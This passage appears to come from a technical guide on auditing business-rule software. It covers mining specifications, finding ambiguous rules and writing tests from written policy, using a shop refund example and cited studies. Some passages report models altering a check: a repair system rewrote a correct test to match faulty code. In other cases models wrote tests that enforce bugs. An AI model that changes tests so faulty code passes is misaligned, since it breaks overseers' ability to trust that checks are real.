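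Passing can also mean little, because many postconditions are too weak. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) asked models to write postconditions for 420 Python and Java functions, then tried them on correct code and on deliberately damaged versions. GPT-5's postconditions held on the correct code 48% of the time, but only 26% of its attempts also rejected every damaged version. In most of the failures the researchers inspected, the postconditions put too few limits on the value the function returned. The refund postcondition above has the same weakness. It rules out a negative refund but accepts the $40 that the function wrongly gives on day 30.

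A postcondition on `refund` also can't express R4, which depends on the whole order. Lahiri describes later tools that write conditions for a whole module instead of a single function. Those tools would suit rules like R4 better.

### Inferring invariants from program runs

Daikon, a tool that predates language models, needs no code comments. It runs a program many times, records the values of variables as each function starts and finishes, and tests simple statements about them, such as "the result is never negative". It discards any statement that fails in any run and reports the rest as likely invariants.

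Daikon's results depend heavily on which runs it analyzes. Endres and colleagues tried it on 101 Defects4J bugs that model-written postconditions or another tool had caught. Daikon produced postconditions for 78 of the bugs, but only three of these postconditions distinguished the faulty code from the fixed code, and two of those were incorrect. One was that a function always returned about 1.00002 or 1.5, apparently because the tests had produced no other values. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Daikon because it leaves out bugs that only Daikon might have caught.

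Daikon keeps only statements that the refund function satisfies, so it will never report that the function breaks R3. It might report that sale items are never refunded, and a reader who knows the policy could then ask what happens to faulty sale items.

### Rules buried in old code

Many banks, insurers and government agencies still run programs written in COBOL, a business programming language invented in 1959. These programs have often gone through extensive changes without their original developers, according to *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025). When an organisation asks a model to translate one into a modern language, the old code may be the only record of a rule. Ahmed and Galib (2026), in *AgentModernize*, describe a translated telecom program that compiled without errors but had lost a fifteen-year-old exemption for suspended accounts.

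Ahmed and Galib measured rule extraction on eight invented programs of 195 to 310 lines, each with 12 to 15 known rules. Their system recovered 92.3% of the known rules, and 90.2% of the rules it listed were correct. New programs written from the rules with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, behaved as expected in only about 24% of checks.

Larger programs are harder to summarise. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) checks a specification by asking questions about it. A model reads the old code and writes a question with its answer, such as which discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000. A second model call answers the question using only the specification, and a third compares the two answers. In a demonstration credit-card system of 15 COBOL programs, the initial specifications gave the right answer to 59% of 911 questions. Most of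 the failures were omissions. The specifications lacked a clear answer to 256 questions and contradicted the code on 120.

Seven rounds of revision raised agreement to 89%, but an expert who checked 30 of the edits found that 5 had added false statements. On a private system of about 480,000 lines, agreement fell from 86% to 43% after a further step made the specification more abstract, mainly because the new version left out behaviour described in the earlier one. Auditors should therefore work from the earlier, more detailed specification.

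All these scores measure agreement with the old code, which may be wrong. *IRONPROOF* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which a solver either proves that a Python translation is equivalent to a model of the COBOL program or finds a case where the two differ. If Colorado had translated its benefits system into a new language this way, a successful proof would have meant that the new code contained the same wrong rules.

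Old code may also enforce only part of a rule. *Semantic Reverse Engineering Legacy Software Applications with ChatGPT, Gemini AI, and Claude* (2026) discusses a database of rulers in which two people may not rule the same country at once unless, for example, they were married or parent and child. One piece of the code prevented users from replacing a spouse in a couple who had ruled together, which enforced only part of the rule. ChatGPT misread this code as preventing certain marriages. An auditor who relied on the code alone would have recorded a much narrower rule than the owner intended.

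The old program's behaviour is still worth recording. Customers may have relied on an exemption for fifteen years, and the rule owner may want to keep it even if it began as a programmer's mistake. The entry should name the old program as its source and remain unconfirmed until the owner decides.

### When the rules come from the program under audit

The main danger in specification mining is that an auditor judges a program by rules extracted from that same program. The program's errors then become part of the standard, so it passes despite them. Tests derived from the code have the same flaw.

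A model may write a specification that matches faulty code even when it detects the fault. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, planted subtle bugs in 50 C programs and asked DeepSeek-R1 to write three specifications for each. When the functions kept their original names, the model detected the bug in 110 of 150 attempts. But unless told otherwise, it wrote specifications for the code as it stood. One program was supposed to recognise palindromes, words that read the same backwards, but it compared the first letter with an invisible marker after the last letter. The model detected the mistake, concluded that it had to describe the code as given, and did so. When told that the code might contain bugs and asked for the intended behaviour, the model wrote specifications that came closer to what the programs were meant to do.

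Changing the prompt works for palindromes, which the model learned about in training, but it can't supply this shop's refund terms. The code `days < 30` doesn't show whether the shop meant to include day 30, and `0.80` would look just as reasonable if the policy said 85%.

Rules mined from the code can still suggest questions. The refund function would yield at least three:

| Rule mined from the code | What the written policy provides | What the auditor does |
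|---|---|---|
| Sale items get no refund | R3 makes an exception for faulty items | Reports an error |
| Customers get a full refund before day 30 | R1 includes day 30 | Reports an error |
| Customers get nothing after day 60 | Nothing | Asks management |

If management approves the third rule, it goes on the list with management as its source. Until then, it remains an open question. Mining this function would never turn up R4, because the function omits it.

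## Finding and settling ambiguity in the rules

A complete list of rules can still permit more than one program. R1, for instance, doesn't specify when its 30 days start. Suppose a customer buys a $40 item on 1 March, receives it on 6 March and returns it on 3 April. The return comes 33 days after the purchase but 28 days after the delivery. If the count starts with the purchase, R2 applies and the customer gets $32 in store credit. If it starts with the delivery, R1 applies and the customer gets $40 back.

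Management may never have noticed that a rule is ambiguous, because people who write a rule usually have one reading in mind and find their own wording clear. A concrete case, with a particular customer and particular dates, makes it hard to avoid choosing between readings. An auditor can find such cases by comparing programs, and a computer can do much of the searching.

### Searching for a case that splits two programs

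The search for ambiguity needs at least two versions of the rules, such as programs that different models have written from the same policy without seeing each other's work. The auditor looks for a case in which two programs give different answers, and can do this before anyone knows the right one. If the owner of the rules intends a single answer for that case, at most one of the two programs can match it, and the owner only has to say which, if either.

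Such cases can be easy to miss when testing by hand. If delivery takes five days, the two readings of R1 differ for returns on days 31 to 35 and days 61 to 65 after the purchase. In the second range, one program still gives store credit while the other is past the period the policy covers. Tests on day 10 and day 45 would miss both differences. A computer can try every return date with every plausible delivery time in a moment.

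But the auditor must compare programs that take the raw facts as input, here the purchase, delivery and return dates. The refund function shown earlier takes a number called `days`, so someone has already chosen between 33 and 28 before it runs. Comparing ten versions of that function would never reveal the question of whether to count from purchase or delivery.

R4 needs an even wider search, because its ambiguity shows up only when the search tries several returns in a row. Suppose a customer buys three $40 items with free shipping and returns one, which brings the order down to $80 and costs them $8. A month later they return another. The wording suggests a single deduction, but a program that checks the order's value at every return would deduct $8 again. Ignoring the time limits, the customer gets back $72 in total if the program deducts once and $64 if it deducts twice.

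### Choosing the question with TiCoder

With many versions there are many differences, and a rule owner won't sit through all of them. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a system called TiCoder that picks the questions likely to eliminate the most programs. It works as follows:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
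2. A model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with an expected output.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
4. It ranks the tests by how evenly they split the candidates. If *a* candidates pass a test and *b* fail it, the test scores min(*a*, *b*) / max(*a*, *b*). Candidates that crash don't count.
5. It shows the user the top test and asks whether the program should pass it. The user answers "pass", "fail" or "undefined", which means that the function isn't supposed to handle that input. In one variant the user supplies the correct output instead.
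6. It removes every candidate that contradicts the answer. "Undefined" removes none.
7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests.
8. It returns the approved tests and the surviving candidates, starting with those that pass the most tests.

Suppose a model writes ten refund programs. Six count the days from purchase and four count them from delivery. A test that expects $40 for the 3 April return passes on four and fails on six, so it scores 4/6, or about 0.67. A test of a return after one week passes on all ten and scores 0. TiCoder would present the 3 April test for approval, and if management approved the $40, it would discard the six programs that count from purchase.

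An answer of "undefined" doesn't help TiCoder choose among programs, but it can be the most useful answer in an audit. If management says it has never decided what happens after day 60, the auditor has found a gap in the policy that choosing among the existing programs can't fill.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 programmers. Each did three short tasks, one without TiCoder, one with the pass/fail version and one with the version that asks for outputs. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five. The correct program came with the exercise, and a model had written the four wrong ones. Participants judged the code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% with the pass/fail version. They were correct 64% of the time when they had to supply outputs, but the improvement over working without TiCoder was not statistically significant. Participants reported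 less mental effort with either version and took no longer.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for business rules. Lahiri, who worked on TiCoder, later described the participants as professional developers, but ten of the fifteen were PhD students and the other five worked at Microsoft. The tasks came from a collection of beginners' exercises, and the researchers had arranged for each test to catch one or two of the wrong programs. The researchers also answered questions about the tasks, because they wanted participants to know what the code should do. The study shows that examples help people recognise code that does what they already want, but it didn't test whether examples help people decide what they want, as a manager who has never thought about delivery dates would have to.

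One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. When participants were shown the list 1, 2, 4, 6 and the proposed answer 0, they all agreed that it was right. When asked to work out the answer themselves, half wrongly said 3. People seem to find it easier to judge a proposed answer than to produce one, although they might also have accepted a wrong proposal. In TiCoder, a wrong answer from the user removes every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question.

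### Disagreements about European law

Trying every input becomes impractical when a rule combines dozens of conditions. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) uses a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The researchers asked nine models to formalise each of ten provisions of EU law as a tree of conditions joined by "and" and "or". The solver then searched for facts on which two trees give opposite results.

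They illustrate the method with an invented rule on keeping personal data. An organisation may keep data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The rule then lists two grounds, an expired retention period and a request for erasure, without saying whether one is enough. Write *b* for the legal basis, *p* for the expired period and *e* for the request. The two readings of when the organisation may keep the data are:

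- Either ground is enough: *b* and not (*p* or *e*)
- Both grounds are necessary: *b* and not (*p* and *e*)

They disagree exactly when *b* is true and only one of *p* and *e* is true. A model turns one of these patterns into a story with a question that a lawyer can answer without reading any logic. For example, a hospital has a legal basis for holding a patient's records, the retention period ended last month, and the patient hasn't asked for erasure. May the hospital keep the records?

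On the real provisions, Vernie and Grabmair found 304 pairs of formalisations with enough in common to compare. About half disagreed somewhere, and even pairs with similar structure could reach different decisions. A single pair could produce up to 58,283 minimal patterns of disagreement, most of them variations on a few underlying differences. The researchers grouped patterns with the same root cause and capped the number per provision, which left 148 cases for people to read.

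One case was a system sold to police forces that infers a person's race from biometric data. The EU's AI Act prohibits such systems but makes an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models' formalisations prohibited the system and four allowed it, depending on whether the exception was taken to cover all law enforcement use or only lawfully acquired data. Legal commentators also disagree about how to read this exception, so the search had found a real ambiguity.

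Another disagreement came from a model's mistake. Under EU consumer law, a contract term that the parties did not negotiate individually can be unfair. Kimi K2.5 required two conditions for a term to count as not negotiated, when either was enough. Someone who knows the law can correct that without asking a legislator. The models had also seen only the text of each article, whereas a lawyer would have consulted definitions, guidelines and court decisions. An auditor should likewise check related documents before asking the owner anything, since the shop's delivery terms may already specify when the return period starts.

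The search can't find a misreading that every version shares. Kimi K2.5 and another model, GLM-5.1, interpreted the two conditions differently but made the same error about what counts as negotiated, so comparing them could not expose that error. Similarly, if all ten refund programs count from the purchase date, the test about 3 April scores 0 and TiCoder never shows it to the user. Using models from different companies may help, but they are trained on much of the same text.

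### Looking for assumptions in one program

An auditor can also examine a single program for choices that the request didn't determine. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) calls such a choice an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and some alternative would also satisfy the request but behave differently on at least one input. Counting from the purchase date meets all three conditions, even if every model does it.

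Wu's system gives a model the request and the code and asks it to list the design decisions that the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative to each. In an early comparison on 30 tasks, this worked better than having a model write the questions it would ask before coding. Those questions tended to be about what might matter, while the code shows what the model chose.

Wu counted 676 assumptions across 180 short programming tasks, or 3.8 per task. A seven-line function for finding two numbers with a given sum contained four: it returned the numbers' positions instead of the numbers, stopped at the first pair, returned an empty list if no pair existed, and used a fast method that takes more memory. The last is about performance, as were 22% of all the assumptions, and would not interest a shop manager. None of Wu's six categories is specifically for business policy.

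The lists are also incomplete. Wu scored them with F₁, which combines the share of known assumptions found with the share of reported ones that are right, and runs from 0 to 1. The best combination of open models scored 0.82 when a reported assumption only had to be of the same general kind as a known one, but 0.66 when it had to identify the same decision. GPT-4o scored higher, but it had written the reference lists, and people checked the lists for only 30 tasks. Newer models probably do better. Some reported assumptions were invented, such as a one-hour expiry that the code didn't contain, so the auditor should confirm each one in the code before taking it to the owner.

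### Agreeing on terms first

People also interpret ambiguous rules differently when they turn them into code. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three legally trained research assistants encode parts of the Australian Copyright Act. In the first week, the assistants worked alone on the exceptions for research, criticism, parody and news reporting, and their encodings were on average only 4.27% similar. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on the key terms. They then coded alone again, and similarity rose to 57.64%.

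The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only three coders and they worked on different sections of the Act each week. Some of it probably came from using the same names for things rather than understanding the law in the same way. A follow-up, *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), gave two groups of four people a fixed method for defining terms and reported a further improvement. Witt and colleagues also stress that similar code isn't necessarily correct. Even in the second week their coders made different interpretive choices, which somebody had to assess against the law.

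The terms to define in the refund policy include "day", "price", "sale item", "faulty" and "order". Defining "day" as a calendar day after delivery settles the 3 April case before anyone writes code. But if every program follows the same definition, comparing the programs for disagreements won't reveal that the term was ambiguous. It therefore makes sense to have the first versions written independently, take their differences to the owner, and only then set shared definitions.

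### When to ask, and how

A question is worth the owner's time if the readings lead to different decisions in a realistic case, existing documents don't settle it, and the difference matters. Suppose the shop handles 200 returns a year on the disputed days, at an average price of $40. The wrong reading would cost customers $1,600 a year and give them store credit when they were due money, which justifies a short conversation. If the question is whether to round 80% of $39.99 up or down, a developer can pick a convention and write it down.

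Multiplying the money at stake by how often a case arises is a poor way to choose questions for the owner when a single error can do serious harm. An exception to a Medicaid rule may apply to only a few patients, but an error could cause any of them to lose treatment. Such questions should go to the owner even if they rarely arise.

The order of questions also matters. Fakhoury and colleagues simulated users who always answered correctly, and found that the first question brought most of the benefit. On one set of exercises, the share of GPT-4's top-ranked programs that were correct rose from 67% to 82% after one pass/fail question, and only to 84% after five. A refund policy has several unrelated ambiguities, so it will need more than one question, but one for each root cause should be enough at first. *Know Your Limits* (2026) proposes another way to narrow the choice. A solver finds the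 smallest set of assumptions that would change the answer to a legal question, and a lawyer decides whether to accept them. For the 3 April return, that set might contain only "the 30 days start on delivery".

The auditor should give the owner the dates and both outcomes, and ask for the reason as well as the decision. An answer of "$40" alone might mean that the count starts on delivery, or that it starts on purchase but leaves out weekends. A second case can show which is meant. If the same customer returns the item on 8 April, 33 days have passed since delivery but fewer than 30 working days since purchase, so the first reading gives $32 in store credit and the second gives $40.

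### Recording the answer

Suppose management confirms that the count starts on delivery. Wu's system stores each assumption with a description, a reason, the alternatives, its severity and the lines of code it affects, much as software architects record major design decisions. A business rule also needs an owner and dates:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | When does the 30-day period in R1 start? |
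| Case | $40 item bought 1 March, delivered 6 March, returned 3 April |
| Decision | $40 refund, because day 1 is the day after delivery |
| Rejected reading | Count from purchase, which gives $32 in store credit |
| Decided by | The shop's management, with the name and date |
| In force from | To be confirmed by management |
| Also affects | R2, which counts days 31 to 60 in the same way |

Deciding when a reading takes effect can be awkward. If management always meant the delivery date, the shop has underpaid some earlier customers and may owe them money. If management has only now decided, the new reading may apply only to later returns. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the related point that legal records need both the date on which a provision applied to an act and the version in force when someone evaluated it.

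Someone then has to change the code, which can break other things. When Wu's system rewrote only the lines that depended on a revised assumption, 17% of the resulting programs no longer compiled, usually because the change had broken another part. When a model edited the whole program instead, the result always compiled, though Wu didn't test whether these programs made the right decisions.

A later edit can also remove a settled rule. *FlowCheck* records 23 failures, some of which happened this way. In that study, three AI systems built four web applications in four stages. When a later request allowed several speakers per slot, all three systems dropped the earlier rule that a speaker could occupy only one slot in a schedule. The case in the record should therefore become a permanent test.

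FlowCheck lets people state some expectations without reading code. A user clicks on parts of the running application to express a rule such as "when I press this button, the total changes", and the tool checks the code for a path that breaks the rule. It could fully check 11 of the 23 kinds of failure. The researchers then planted 30 violations in four other applications, and FlowCheck caught them all without false alarms, while the best model they tried found 26. But the researchers had already written the relevant rules in FlowCheck's language, and no end users took part. They plan to study whether people without programming experience can write useful rules this way. FlowCheck also checks only where a value comes from, not what a calculation produces, so it couldn't distinguish a $40 refund from a $32 one.

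### When owners disagree or a rule needs judgement

Two people may both claim to own a rule. The shop's finance manager might want the return period to start on purchase, while the head of customer service has been telling customers that it starts on delivery. The auditor can show them the 3 April case and count the past returns that their disagreement affects, but shouldn't choose between them or settle the question by a majority vote of models. The question goes to whoever has authority over both. Until that person decides, the program can send returns on the disputed days to a member of staff, or apply a reading that someone with authority has approved and that is recorded as temporary.

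When the rules come from legislation, the agency that runs the program may not have final authority over what they mean. Witt and colleagues cite Australia's "robodebt" system, whose legal errors led the government to raise hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts and resulted in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. Outside evidence can sometimes help with a disputed reading. For example, *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) tests one against disclosures. But a court may still have to decide what the law means.

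Some questions can't be answered in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Australian commentators who think that code suits only rules that spell out exactly what to do, and that a person has to decide wherever the law calls for judgement. R3 calls for such a judgement, because someone has to look at a pair of boots and decide whether they are faulty. A programmer who replaces "faulty" with something a computer can check, such as a complaint within 14 days, is writing a new rule, which only management can adopt.

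The program can still ask a clerk to judge whether the item is faulty, require a reason, and apply R1 or R2 once the clerk has answered. The auditor then checks that the program waits for that answer. The refund function shown earlier does not, since it refuses every sale item before anyone has looked at it.

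## Writing tests whose expected answers come from the rule

Once the rule owner has settled what a rule means, an auditor can write tests for it without looking at the program. Each test states the facts of a case and the correct answer under the rule, which makes it specification-derived in Mughal and Bilal's classification. Models can also write such tests, and they write much better ones when they have the rule and haven't seen the code.

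### From clauses to cases

R2 gives the customer 80% of the price as store credit from day 31 to day 60. A program can get the amount, the form of payment, the first day or the last day wrong. A test return on day 45 checks the amount and the form of payment. The first day needs two tests, because a program that switches to store credit a day early fails on day 30 and one that switches a day late fails on day 31. The last day needs tests on days 60 and 61 for the same reason. R3 needs one test with an ordinary sale item, which the shop refuses, and one with a faulty sale item, which it accepts.

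In the table, the shoes cost $50 at full price, and the boots are on sale for $30, down from $50. Management decided that day 1 is the day after delivery.

| Item | Day of return | Expected result | Reason for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes | 30 | $50 in money | Last day of R1 |
| Shoes | 31 | $40 in store credit | First day of R2 |
| Shoes | 45 | $40 in store credit | Normal case of R2 |
| Shoes | 60 | $40 in store credit | Last day of R2 |
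| Shoes | 61 | Not settled | No rule covers returns after day 60 |
| Sale boots, no fault | 10 | Refused | Normal case of R3 |
| Sale boots, no fault | 45 | Refused | R3 also applies in R2's period |
| Sale boots, faulty | 10 | Accepted, amount not settled | Exception in R3 |
| Sale boots, faulty | 45 | Accepted, amount and form not settled | Exception in R3, in R2's period |
| Sale boots, faulty | 61 | Not settled | No rule covers returns after day 60 |

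The refund function shown earlier fails three of these tests (the shoes on day 30 and the faulty boots on days 10 and 45) and passes the five others that have a settled answer.

The return of the faulty boots on day 45 could have at least three outcomes. If R2 applies to what the customer paid, the refund is $24 in store credit. But R1 refers to "the price paid" and R2 only to "the price", so someone could argue for 80% of the original $50, which is $40. Management might also prefer to return the full $30 in money, since the shop sold a faulty item. The auditor should ask rather than fill in the likeliest figure. In the meantime, a test can check that the program does not refuse the boots, since the policy does settle that.

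A test case must use facts for which the right rule and likely mistakes give different results. Suppose the only test of R3 used ordinary sale boots returned on day 75. A program that ignored sales but refused everything after day 60 would pass. The sale item should therefore be returned on a day when the shop would accept a full-price one. If the program counts the days itself, the test should supply dates instead of a day count. For shoes delivered on 6 March, day 30 is 5 April.

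In Python, the test for day 30 could look like this:

```python
def test_last_day_of_full_refund():
    # R1: "within 30 days" includes day 30
    assert refund(shoes, days=30) == (50, "money")
```

The comment names the rule, so anyone who sees the test fail can check the expected answer against the policy.

### An experiment on giving the tester the rules

Writing out cases like these takes more effort than asking a model to test the program thoroughly. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) measured how much having the rules helps a model write tests. They wrote 18 small Python tasks, each with a short request, or ticket, that left out some of the required behaviour. One ticket was for a function that keeps a number within a range, but it omitted the rule that a lower limit above the upper one is an error.

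A model wrote each function from the ticket alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for it, without seeing the code, from one of two prompts. One prompt contained the ticket and the full list of rules, about five per task, with instructions to write one test per rule. The other contained only the ticket, with instructions to write the same number of tests and include invalid inputs, errors and boundary values. If a test failed, a model tried to repair the function. A hand-written "gold" set of tests then determined whether the function was correct. These tests covered more than the listed rules, and no model ever saw them.

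On the eight main tasks, every function ended up correct when the tester had the rules, compared with 62% when it had only the ticket and the reminder. The gap was the same whether Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 had written the code, even though the tester without the rules got an extra round of repairs. With rule-based tests, all the functions by Haiku, the smallest of the three models, were correct, compared with 54% of those by Opus, the largest, with no tests.

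Unlike the other prompt, the one with the rules also split the task into parts and included a request for a test of each. To find out which difference mattered, Haeri and Ghelichi tried several prompts on the same 30 faulty functions.

| What the tester received | Faulty functions caught, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The ticket | 0 |
| The ticket, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The ticket, with an instruction to plan the behaviours to test | 2 |
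| The ticket, with a reminder about invalid inputs and boundaries | 18 |
| The ticket and the rules as a plain paragraph | 27 |
| The ticket and the rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

Most of the gain came from knowing the rules, in whatever form. The list helped a little because it made the tester write a test for each rule. Even then, a test could miss a violation of its rule. One task added later required a chunk size of at least 1. The tester tried 0, which the program rejected, and missed that the program accepted −1.

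Catching a fault did not always lead to a fix either. Tests written without the rules caught 18 of the 30 faulty functions, but the repairs made only 11 of them correct. In another task, a function had to write durations as text and leave out units that were zero. The tester without that rule expected "1h 0m 0s" for one hour instead of "1h", and the model used that wrong answer to guide its repair.

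Tests can also reject correct code. On three tasks with trickier behaviour, the tester without the rules wrongly rejected correct code in 33% of checks, and the tester with the rules never did. The mistakes all seem to have happened when the tester, asked for edge cases, tried column number 0 in a function that names spreadsheet columns and assumed that the program should report an error. The specification covered only positive numbers, so it is debatable whether the reference program was wrong to return empty text. In an audit, the tester should have marked the expected answer "not settled".

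### How far the result extends

Haeri and Ghelichi wrote the tasks, the rules and the gold tests, which could have favoured their method. They tried to rule this out with tasks that had outside standards. When models rewrote eight functions from Python's standard library, the real functions provided the correct answers. Tests written with the rules caught all the faults and raised no false alarms, while tests written without them caught 83% and rejected correct code 68% of the time. On six tasks that followed published formats or common conventions, such as the checksum in a book's ISBN, the tester without the rules caught 32% of the faults. Combining eight of its test sets raised the share only to about half, because its tests kept covering the same obvious cases. The gap was smaller but still present when GPT-5.3-codex or Gemini 3.5 Flash filled every role.

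The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. When the researchers reran Sonnet 4.6 as the tester through a different service, it caught all 30 faulty functions without the rules. Opus 4.8 caught half of the faulty functions without the rules and all of them with the rules.

Giving a tester the rules helps most when the programmer didn't have them. It brought no gain on algorithmic problems. On eight tasks where the hard part was the method of calculation, the models made no mistakes to catch. On 24 problems from HumanEval+, a public set of well-specified exercises, tests caught 13 of 22 faulty programs when written with the rules and 14 when written without them.

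This limits what the experiment implies for the refund program, whose author had all four rules and still got some of them wrong. The faults in the experiment were mostly missing checks on invalid input, in functions far smaller than a benefits system. Giving the tester the rules should still help catch an omitted exception or a wrong boundary, but there is little reason to expect the same 38-point improvement.

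The rule owner has to check any list of rules that a model drafts. Haeri and Ghelichi had Sonnet derive the rules from the ticket alone, and tests based on this list caught only 47% of the faulty functions. In the same run, the tester with no list caught all of them. The derived rules restated the ticket, and a tester who writes one test per rule doesn't look beyond the list. When the researchers asked for rules about errors and boundaries, the tests caught every faulty function but rejected correct code 33% of the time. One invented rule required Roman numerals to be in capitals.

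The researchers also deliberately introduced errors into the lists of rules. When they removed the rules about invalid input, the tests caught 6 of the 30 faulty functions instead of all 30. They argue that this failure is visible because the remaining tests stay accurate, but an auditor would see only passing tests. In another trial, they added a false rule that endorsed the fault, and the tests still caught every faulty function because the true rule was also on the list. If a misreading replaces the true rule, none of the tests will check for the correct behavior.

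### Expected answers from business requirements

Ma's pilot came closer to an auditor's situation because its models received plain-language requirements and no code. Ma wrote each requirement by hand from the difference between a faulty version of a Java library and its corrected version, and deliberately kept some of the vagueness of real requirements. Each model wrote a small program to compute the expected results, which Ma compared with a hand-made interpretation of the requirement and with what the library did.

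The best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the requirement on 89% of test cases and with the library on 86%. For Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, the figures were 66% and 64%. Only Gemma-3n agreed slightly more with the library than with the requirement. The differences are small, but an auditor wants closer agreement with the requirement, as the other models showed.

The models did well on simple conditions, such as rejecting text that starts with two dashes. All five got every case right for one time-zone bug. They did worst on a requirement to choose a type of number by counting digits, which takes several steps. Ma found no clear link between how ambiguous a requirement was and how well the models did, but the pilot covered ten bugs and used a single model to rate ambiguity, so it could easily have missed one.

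These results are too weak to justify using the expected answers unchecked, even allowing for newer models. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise found that working from a plain-language specification improved fault detection, but people still had to validate the expected results. This is manageable for a refund policy, because management can check ten rows of a table more easily than they can check a program that computes the answers.

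### How tests inherit faults from the code

Many developers ask a model for a program and then, in the same conversation, for tests of it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how this affects the tests. They had five models solve programming exercises, kept solutions whose faults were fairly hard to detect, and asked the same models for tests. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code.

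A model given both the description and the code detected 13.2 points fewer faults than one given the description alone, and only 1.9 points more than one given the code alone. Asking the model to summarise the code, reason step by step or check its own tests didn't eliminate that 13.2-point difference. Even deliberately vague descriptions on their own worked better than the full description together with the code.

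The tests written after the code ran nearly every line, as the others did, and often reached the faulty behaviour more frequently. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that the difference lies in the expected answers. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also cautions that when the code is faulty, the share of it that tests run is a poor guide to whether they will detect the fault.

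The effect also appears with real bugs. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) asked 11 models to write tests for 318 Java functions, once from the faulty version and once from the corrected one. When the models saw the faulty code, 3.84% of their tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the corrected one, compared with 0.46% when they saw the corrected code. The share of tests that exposed the bug was 2.98% with the faulty code and 8.51% with the corrected code. One function was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they had the same characters, but the faulty version also required them to be stored in the same way. A model that saw this version wrote a test that required the wrong answer. The models that wrote the most useful tests from correct code also tended to write the most misleading ones from faulty code,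 so a more capable model may not solve the problem.

Zhao and colleagues then had the models describe what each faulty function was meant to do, and write tests from that description without the code. The share of tests that exposed bugs rose to 4.50%, and to 4.98% when the models first looked for mistakes in the code. It was only 3.17% when the models had both the description and the code. But 15% of the descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21% of those by Qwen3-Coder-Plus repeated the bug. An auditor with a written policy doesn't need a model to describe what the code should do.

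### When a wrong test stays in the project

A test that agrees with a fault can remain in a project after the conversation that produced it ends. Charoosaei and colleagues, whose planted faults were described earlier, followed 2,480 pairs of a fault and a test that enforced it through later changes to three projects. At the end of the recorded history, between 83% and 91% of the tests still accepted the fault they were paired with. Nearly all the other pairs dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven tests began to detect their fault, all because later changes made the faulty code crash.

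These figures show that ordinary development rarely corrects a wrong expected answer. They don't measure how long a real fault would survive, because the researchers put the same fault back into each later version. The projects' own tests eventually caught the fault in 36% of the pairs in one project, but only 6% and 8% in the other two. When Charoosaei and colleagues put up to 24 faults into one codebase at a time, the tests almost never interfered with each other, so wrong expected answers could accumulate.

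Suppose a model reads the refund function and writes a test called `test_day_30_gives_store_credit`, which passes. A year later, a customer complains and a developer changes `days < 30` to `days <= 30`. The test now fails, and its name makes the old behaviour look like shop policy, so the developer may undo the correction. A reference to R1 in the test would have exposed the mistake, because no rule gives store credit on day 30.

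### What to withhold from the test writer

The auditor should withhold the program's code from whoever writes the tests, whether a person or a model. The auditor should also withhold anything that could reveal how the program implements the rules, such as its output, its existing tests, summaries of the code, and the conversation in which a model wrote it. When Konstantinou and colleagues had a model write tests in that same conversation, the fault detection rate was 11.7 points lower than when the model started afresh from the task description. A new session is therefore worthwhile even with the same model, though the model may misread the rule the same way both times.

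Withholding the code makes sense only if the test writer gets the rule instead. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) asked two older models to fill in the missing expected results in tests for 36 real Java bugs, without a specification. Their answers distinguished the faulty code from the corrected code 41% of the time when they saw only the test, and 54% when they also saw the surrounding class, including the bug. The class presumably contained other clues to the code's purpose, such as comments. Without a written rule, those clues can be worth the risk of copying the bug into the expected results.

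A sufficiently explicit rule can also keep a tester who sees the code from being misled by it. Haeri and Ghelichi showed testers the code of 24 faulty functions. Testers who had the rules still caught all 24, while those without the rules caught none, down from 7 when the code was hidden. The rules in this study named the exact conditions that the programs got wrong, whereas the descriptions Konstantinou and colleagues used left more to interpretation. Business rules are often closer to those descriptions, so hiding the code is still worthwhile, and it takes almost no effort.

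The test writer needs the settled readings, such as counting from delivery, and the list of open questions, so that it doesn't invent answers to them. It also needs to know what form the cases should take, but the program's inputs are a poor guide. R4, the shipping rule, depends on the whole order, so a model told that `refund` takes one item and a number of days can't write a test for it and may leave it out. The auditor can instead ask for each case as plain data, with the order, the dates and the expected refund, and have someone else connect the cases to the program. If the program can't accept a whole order, it can't apply R4, and the auditor learns this before running a test.

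The test writer also shouldn't revise its expected answers after seeing the program's answers. Haeri and Ghelichi tried a system that could change both the code and the tests after a failure, and it sometimes rewrote a correct test to match faulty code. When a test fails, the auditor should check the expected answer against the written rule, and take the case to the owner if the rule doesn't settle it.

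## Testing properties over many generated cases

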